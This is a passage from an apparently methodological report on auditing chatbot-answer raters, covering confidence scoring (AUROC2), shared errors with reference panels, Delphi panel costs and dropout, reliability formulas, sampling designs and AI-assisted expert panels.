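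An auditor could use the 450 individual choices to answer that question by scoring each annotator's confidence twice, once against the constructed label and once against the other two annotators when they agreed. A much higher AUROC2 against colleagues would suggest that confidence was following a common view. With 75 choices per annotator, only the average over all six would be very informative. The first audit suggested in the first section, which scores annotators against their colleagues' majority grade, would give only the second score and so couldn't separate self-knowledge from consensus.

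### Panellists with different training or more information

The obvious remedy is a panel that is unlikely to believe what the raters believe. For the seizure answer, a paramedic would do. Each shared error that such a panel avoids brings the score closer to its true value:

| Confident errors shared, out of 12 | Observed AUROC2 | Confident ratings that match the panel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64 | 80% |
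| 2 | 0.67 | 83% |
| 5 | 0.71 | 88% |
| 10 | 0.81 | 97% |

A panel of the best-informed people from the raters' own background may still share the raters' mistakes. When Koriat split his students by score, the better half answered 63% of the questions correctly and the other half 53%, but both halves showed the same reversal on misleading questions. Professional training helps more, but it introduces shared errors of its own. If the raters are nurses and the panellists are doctors, both may have learned from the same outdated guideline.

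Labelers who look things up are less likely to share the raters' mistakes than labelers who only know more. An auditor could have an ordinary panel and a group of fact-checkers, like Cecil and Freedman's, label the same answers separately, then score the raters against both. If AUROC2 is 0.81 against the panel and 0.64 against the fact-checkers, the auditor should examine the answers that the raters and the panel confidently called harmless and the fact-checkers called harmful. Sending a sample of undisputed answers back to the same panel, the safeguard for deliberating panels, won't expose a belief that all its members hold.

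On value questions, a different panel may bring different values instead of better information. If young raters score well against a young panel on the statin answer and badly against a panel of people over 75, the first score depended on shared standards, and the drop doesn't show that either group was mistaken.

### Answers on which most people are wrong

An auditor can copy Koriat's method by adding chatbot answers that repeat popular misconceptions, provided that good evidence shows each one is wrong. The seizure answer would qualify, but the letter to the mother wouldn't, because nobody can show that the popular verdict on it is wrong.

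If the panel labels these answers without knowing which ones they are, its mistakes show how far it shares the public's errors. The auditor can also score raters on these answers separately, using the evidence as the reference. A rater whose AUROC2 is 0.70 on ordinary answers and 0.40 on the misconceptions is probably relying on how compelling an answer feels. If a rater stays above 0.5 on both, their confidence reflects more than an answer's popularity.

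The auditor shouldn't merge the two scores, because the combined score would depend on how many misconceptions the auditor had chosen to add. Koriat makes the same point about the overall correlation in his study.

Individual raters' scores on misconceptions will often be unusable. In the experiment with lines, 8 of the 39 students were wrong on all eight misleading pairs, so nobody could compare their confidence when right and when wrong. If raters are right 23% of the time, as the students were on misleading general-knowledge questions, each will get about 5 of 20 misconceptions right. Scores averaged over 50 raters would rest on about 230 correct judgements, enough to show whether the group as a whole is more confident when wrong than when right.

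### Later outcomes and predicted agreement

Outcomes don't depend on what raters and panellists believe, so they are a good check on forecasts of harm, but they are slow to arrive and noisy. Suppose a piece of bad advice raises the share of users who get hurt from 1% to 3%. Almost everyone who follows it will be fine, so one user's outcome is weak evidence about the advice. Researchers would need to follow about 770 users who received the advice and 770 similar users who didn't to detect the difference reliably (with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level). That is feasible for common types of advice, such as when to stop a statin, but not for every answer in an audit. Outcomes also don't show whether a 3% risk was acceptable.

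Asking raters how many others would agree with them takes much less work, and an auditor might already do this for contested answers. The auditor can then compare ratings whose raters expected similar levels of agreement. If, within those groups, confidence no longer distinguishes ratings that match the panel from ratings that don't, it was adding little information beyond the raters' sense of what others think.

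It is a weak remedy for shared mistakes, though. A rater who believes in the spoon will say "95% sure" and "nine in ten would agree", and the panel will confirm both figures. Koriat et al. report that when people predict others' responses, they are also surer of the common prediction, even on items where it is wrong. If the self-consistency model is right, people's confidence can follow popular opinion without their knowing what that opinion is, so a rater's estimate of support may miss much of the influence that the auditor wants to remove.

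## What does a panel cost, and which items deserve one?

Second panels, fact-checkers and extra chatbot answers can all make an audit more trustworthy, but they cost money. An auditor with a fixed budget has to decide how many answers to label, how many people should label each one, and which answers don't need a panel.

### Building the budget

The labelling itself costs:

answers × panellists × rounds × minutes per answer × hourly rate ÷ 60

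In an invented example, five panellists each judge all 200 answers in two rounds, spending five minutes per answer in each round. The total is 10,000 minutes, or about 167 hours, which costs $25,000 at $150 an hour. Each panellist works for about 33 hours and earns $5,000.

*RAND Methodological Guidance for Conducting and Critically Appraising Delphi Panels* (Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues, 2023) also lists work outside the questionnaires, such as recruiting and keeping panellists, running a pilot test and moderating discussion. The table includes invented figures for some of this work.

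| Part of the budget | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling | 167 hours at $150 | $25,000 |
| Training | 5 people × 1.5 hours at $150 | $1,125 |
| Recruitment | 20 staff hours at $60 | $1,200 |
| Facilitation | 60 staff hours at $60 | $3,600 |
| Replacing one panellist who leaves after round one | 18.2 hours at $150 | $2,725 |
| Total | | $33,650 |

Training can cost far more than this. *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) cites studies that trained people for 39 to 40 hours in a formal scheme for scoring counselling sessions. Forty hours for each of the five panellists would cost $30,000, more than the labelling. Kiuchi and colleagues skipped this training and instead averaged the ratings of several counselling professionals.

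### Pay, time and dropout in real panels

Published panels often pay much less than $150 an hour. Kiuchi and colleagues paid 500 yen, a few US dollars, for each set of three counselling transcripts. Experts gave each transcript five quality scores, rated how natural the client seemed, and wrote comments. If a set took half an hour, the pay was 1,000 yen an hour. Fifteen experts completed 54 sets, so paying for every set would have cost 27,000 yen, but some experts were co-authors and were not paid.

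Other studies offer a token of thanks. *Establishing standards of care for forensic mental health* gave panellists with lived experience a gift card worth 20 Canadian dollars. *Quality indicators for collaborative care networks in persistent somatic symptoms* let each panellist direct one euro to charity in the first round, two in the second and three in the third.

An auditor shouldn't count on such generosity, because these panels usually take much less time. In *Resolving Challenges in HIV Cure–Related Research*, each round took 30 to 60 minutes, compared with nearly 17 hours per round in the invented example. Professionals may volunteer an hour to shape standards in their field, but they would expect to be paid for 33 hours of labelling for a technology company.

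Delphi rounds also take a long time. *Defining and measuring multimorbidity in primary care in Singapore* took four to six weeks per round, including analysis. The HIV panel's four rounds ran for 16 months, long enough for a developer to replace the chatbot under study. Remote panels avoid travel and scheduling, but each panellist still has to read every answer.

Dropout is the least predictable part of running a panel. Gargon, Crew and colleagues (2019), in *Higher number of items associated with significantly lower response rates*, examined 31 Delphi studies in health research. Between 45% and 100% of invited panellists completed the second round of voting, and the figure was about 80% or more in 25 of the studies. Response rates were 1.4 percentage points lower for every ten additional items. The longest list had 148 items, so the data don't show what would happen with 200. Chatbot answers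 also take longer to read than one-line items, so dropout may differ for them.

If each of five panellists has an 80% chance of returning for round two, the chance that all five return is only 33%. An organiser who starts with seven has an 85% chance of keeping at least five. The plan should also state whether losses begin with the first questionnaire or after it. *Conceptual framework for task shifting and task sharing* planned for a 40% loss of experts in each of three rounds, and invited 40 to keep 12. About 14 would remain if the losses occur only between rounds, but about 9 if 40% of those invited also ignore the first questionnaire.

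Dropout can also change the verdicts. Gargon and colleagues warn that people with minority opinions may leave, which would make the panel look more united than it was. An auditor can check for this by comparing the first-round votes of those who left and those who stayed.

### What additional panellists buy

The Spearman–Brown formula predicts the reliability of an average of *k* panellists' ratings from the reliability *r* of one panellist's:

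reliability of the average = kr/[1 + (k − 1)r]

The three psychiatrists who disagreed about mental health answers had a pooled single-rater reliability of 0.269. The formula gives 0.807/1.538, or 0.52, for the average of their ratings, close to the 0.525 that *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* reports. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), which also concerns mental health conversations, one person's safety ratings had a reliability of 0.31. The table applies the formula to both single-rater reliabilities and adds the labelling cost from the invented example.

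| Panellists | Starting from 0.269 | Starting from 0.31 | Labelling cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.31 | $5,000 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 0.57 | $15,000 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.69 | $25,000 |
| 9 | 0.77 | 0.80 | $45,000 |
| 11 | 0.80 | 0.83 | $55,000 |
| 20 | 0.88 | 0.90 | $100,000 |

The first few panellists make the most difference. Going from one to five raises the lower figure by 0.38 for $20,000, while going from 11 to 20 raises it by 0.08 for $45,000. *Understanding occupational safety and health surveillance* cites research in which Delphi reliability fell rapidly below six panellists and improved little beyond 12. The formula gives a smoother curve, with no threshold at six or 12.

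The pooled figure of 0.269 is also too high for an audit of harm. A single psychiatrist's reliability was 0.161 for likelihood of harm alone, so a panel whose average rating had a reliability of 0.80 would need 21 psychiatrists and cost $105,000.

The formula assumes that panellists' errors are independent, so it applies to first-round ratings but not to ratings that panellists revise after seeing each other's. A larger panel makes the average rating more repeatable, but the psychiatrists still apply different standards.

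More training doesn't necessarily remove such differences either. In *SAFE-Teen* (2026), ten clinicians rated chatbots' conversations with adolescents, three per conversation. They attended two calibration sessions, but alpha was still only 0.55, and they struggled to agree on how to balance different approaches to safety.

### How many answers one rater's score needs

A perfect panel would still leave chance variation in a rater's AUROC2. With two confidence levels, its standard error is approximately:

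½ × √[h(1 − h)/C + w(1 − w)/W]

Here *C* is the number of judgements that match the reference and *W* is the number that don't. *h* is the share of matches that the rater gave with high confidence, and *w* is the same share for mismatches. Doubling the first section's example to 200 answers gives 140 matches and 60 mismatches, with *h* at 0.69 and *w* at 0.40. The standard error is 0.037, or about 0.04 after allowing for a finer confidence scale, so the 95% interval around a score of 0.64 runs from about 0.56 to 0.72.

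The 60 mismatches account for almost three-quarters of the variance, so adding easy answers that the rater gets right barely improves precision. Halving the standard error takes about four times as many answers in the same mix.

Comparing individual raters is even more expensive. Suppose two raters judge separate sets of answers and their true scores are 0.05 apart. The auditor would need about 2,000 answers per rater to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At $125 to label each answer, each set would cost $250,000. Two groups of ten raters could instead judge the same 200 answers, giving 2,000 ratings per group, but an error in one answer's label would affect all 20 ratings of that answer, and differences between raters within each group would add uncertainty.

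### More answers or more panellists?

Suppose the auditor can collect 1,000 independent votes, each panellist is wrong on 20% of answers, and the majority sets the label. The table shows the results for a rater who is right 70% of the time and has a true AUROC2 of 0.64. The last column combines the bias from wrong labels with chance variation, as the square root of the sum of their squares.

| Answers × panellists | Wrong labels | Expected AUROC2 | Standard error | Typical total error |
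|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 × 1 | 20% | 0.58 | 0.016 | 0.07 |
| 333 × 3 | 10% | 0.61 | 0.028 | 0.05 |
| 200 × 5 | 6% | 0.62 | 0.037 | 0.04 |
| 111 × 9 | 2% | 0.64 | 0.050 | 0.05 |

Three to nine panellists give similar results. One panellist per answer gives a precise but biased estimate. If the auditor knew the 20% error rate exactly and corrected for it, one panellist per answer would be the best design, with a standard error of 0.030 compared with 0.043 for five. To estimate that rate, the auditor needs several people to label some of the same answers. Using one panellist per answer also requires each rater to judge 1,000 answers, which adds to the raters' wages.

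Research on evaluating AI models also shows that the best split between more items and more raters per item depends on the score. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating a set of documents once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many twice. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) simulated comparisons of two models from five real datasets. For every dataset, 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough to compare the models on at least one measure, but the design that needed the fewest ratings almost always used more than ten raters per item. Measures that use the whole spread of responses benefited most from extra raters.

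This suggests spending more on panellists when the auditor scores raters against vote shares, and more on answers when each answer has a single, fairly reliable label. None of these studies measured AUROC2, so the calculations above are a better guide to the numbers.

Panellists also have habits, such as strictness, that carry over from one answer to the next. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that accounting for this raised the best number of raters per item from 40 to 100 for one measure on a chatbot safety dataset. An auditor who treats a strict panellist's 200 votes as independent will overestimate the audit's precision.

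But spreading a small budget over too many people makes each person's error rate hard to estimate. If 50 panellists share 1,000 votes, each casts only 20, which is too few to estimate it well. In *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026), adding judges could worsen the rankings when the total number of comparisons was small, but improved them when it was large.

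### Which answers to send to the panel

A full panel is most useful when discussion could change the label. An auditor can sort answers by the first votes and a sentence of reasons:

| Situation | Suitable treatment |
|---|---|
| The dispute is about a fact that someone can look up | A fact-checker, with a second check on a sample |
| Panellists noticed different things or read the answer differently | A full panel |
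| Panellists agree on the facts but apply different standards | Record the votes and skip further rounds |
| The first votes agree | Keep the label, but send a random sample to the panel |

The auditor can then mix the panel-labelled answers into raters' ordinary work. For example, a rater who judges 100 answers a week might receive ten labelled ones among them, unmarked, and would finish all 200 labelled answers in 20 weeks. If 50 raters judge the same set, the $33,650 panel costs $673 per rater. Raters may discuss memorable answers, so the auditor should retire labelled answers after a while. The auditor also shouldn't tell raters the panel's verdicts until everyone has finished.

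**Targeted sampling** sends more of the doubtful answers to the panel. Suppose 400 of 2,000 answers look doubtful, and a rater is wrong on half of those and 10% of the rest. A random sample of 200 would contain about 36 of the rater's errors. Sampling 100 doubtful and 100 ordinary answers would contain about 60. But to represent all 2,000, each sampled doubtful answer must count four times and each ordinary one 16 times. This uneven weighting makes the 60 errors worth only about as much as 39 equally weighted ones:

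(50 × 4 + 10 × 16)²/(50 × 4² + 10 × 16²) = 39

The overall AUROC2 is therefore no more precise than with a random sample. Targeting does help the auditor report separately on doubtful answers, because the sample now includes 50 errors on them instead of 20.

The sample still needs its random part because any method of finding doubtful answers will miss some mistakes. In *ACT as Human* (2025), an AI model flagged labels that were probably wrong, and people reviewed them. Even when the review budget matched the share of wrong labels, the model missed some of them. Adding a 10% buffer to the budget nearly closed the resulting gap in performance on four of six datasets.

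**Early stopping** saves money on easy answers. Once three panellists vote the same way, two more votes can't change a five-person majority. If each panellist is right 80% of the time, an organiser who collects votes one by one and stops once three match will need 3.6 votes per answer on average instead of five. For 200 answers in one round, this cuts the labelling cost from $12,500 to about $9,100 without changing any majority label. But the auditor loses the exact vote share, since a 3–0 result might have ended 3–2.

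Delphi organisers can also stop collecting ratings on each item once the panel agrees on it. *Protocol for developing an evidence-based expert consensus on efficacy evaluation* removes agreed items from later rounds. If the five panellists agree on 120 of the 200 answers in round one, round two covers only 80, and the two rounds cost $17,500 instead of $25,000.

### AI-assisted Delphi with small senior panels

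Speed and Metwally (2025), in *The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model*, propose a way to use fewer experts. An AI model summarises the published evidence, a small panel of senior experts rates each item and writes reasons, and a human facilitator compares the reasons and classifies the result. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the AI model and tested the method in three phases.

In the first phase, the AI tried to reproduce the conclusions of six published expert consensus documents, using only public sources that predated each document. The paper's results section reports full agreement on 38 of 40 conclusions (95%), but its discussion section gives "84% alignment across 32 items". The AI may also have learned the published conclusions in training, despite the restriction on sources.

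In the second phase, six sleep experts and the AI rated 20 statements about insomnia. The AI matched the majority's direction on 19. On the remaining statement, the AI endorsed a class of sleeping pills without qualification, while the experts gave mixed ratings and worried about long-term data. The AI never cited practical experience or feasibility as a reason, though the experts often did.

In the third phase, two panels of six senior experts, one on endurance training and one on strength training, answered questions in a single round. The endurance panel reached some form of consensus on 132 of 143 items, and the strength panel on all 159. But 94 of the strength panel's items were "conditional consensus", meaning that ratings varied and the facilitator judged that shared conditions reconciled them. Only 60 met the standard for strong consensus. To use a conditional result such as "harmful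 if the user takes insulin", an auditor would have to add the condition to the case.

Speed and Metwally argue that six experts were enough because the sixth raised no new kinds of reasons. That supports using a small panel to collect arguments, but not to decide verdicts, because two panels of six can both raise every relevant argument and still split 4–2 in opposite directions. If one panellist's reliability is 0.269, the average of six has a reliability of only 0.69.

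The savings are uncertain too. Six experts who judge 200 answers once, at five minutes per answer, cost $15,000, compared with $25,000 for five experts and two rounds. If writing reasons raises the time to eight minutes per answer, the cost of the six experts rises to $24,000. The summary may save experts some background reading, but they must still read and judge every answer.

**The AI summary could also bias the panel's verdict.** In the example with five panellists, independent errors made the majority wrong on about 6% of answers. If a summary misled every panellist on a further 5%, the majority would be wrong on about 10.5%, and adding panellists could not bring that below 5%. Agreement would probably rise, so the less accurate panel would look more reliable. On value questions, a summary of the letter to the mother could shift votes just by presenting independence before family ties.

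The study can't show how large this effect is because no comparison panel worked without the AI. It also relied on one facilitator, who prepared the questions with the AI's help and decided how to classify the reasons. Google funded the work and employed both researchers. They leave ethically charged subjects for future research, but a confidence audit most needs a panel for those subjects.

An auditor could test for steering by having panellists vote before they see any summary, then showing each panellist AI summaries for a random half of the answers and asking for a second vote on all of them. If votes move towards the AI's own verdict much more often on the answers with summaries, the summaries are influencing the panel. The auditor should then check some of the changed votes against outside evidence, because a summary can also correct a mistake. A six-person panel judging 200 answers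 would give 600 second votes in each condition, roughly enough to detect a shift from 50% to 60% "harmful".

Replacing the human panel with simulated experts would be cheaper still. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) ran a Delphi with 50 simulated experts, all copies of one small AI model in 40 assigned roles. The copies can make the same mistakes, so the Spearman–Brown formula would overstate how much adding more of them improves reliability.

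Kiuchi and colleagues' results show that an AI's consistency can be misleading. They had four AI systems score the counselling transcripts three times each. The reliability of a single run reached 0.96 in the best case, but all four systems rated overall quality 1.2 to 1.9 points higher than the human experts did on a five-point scale. Running the same system again would make its average steadier but wouldn't bring it closer to the experts' ratings.
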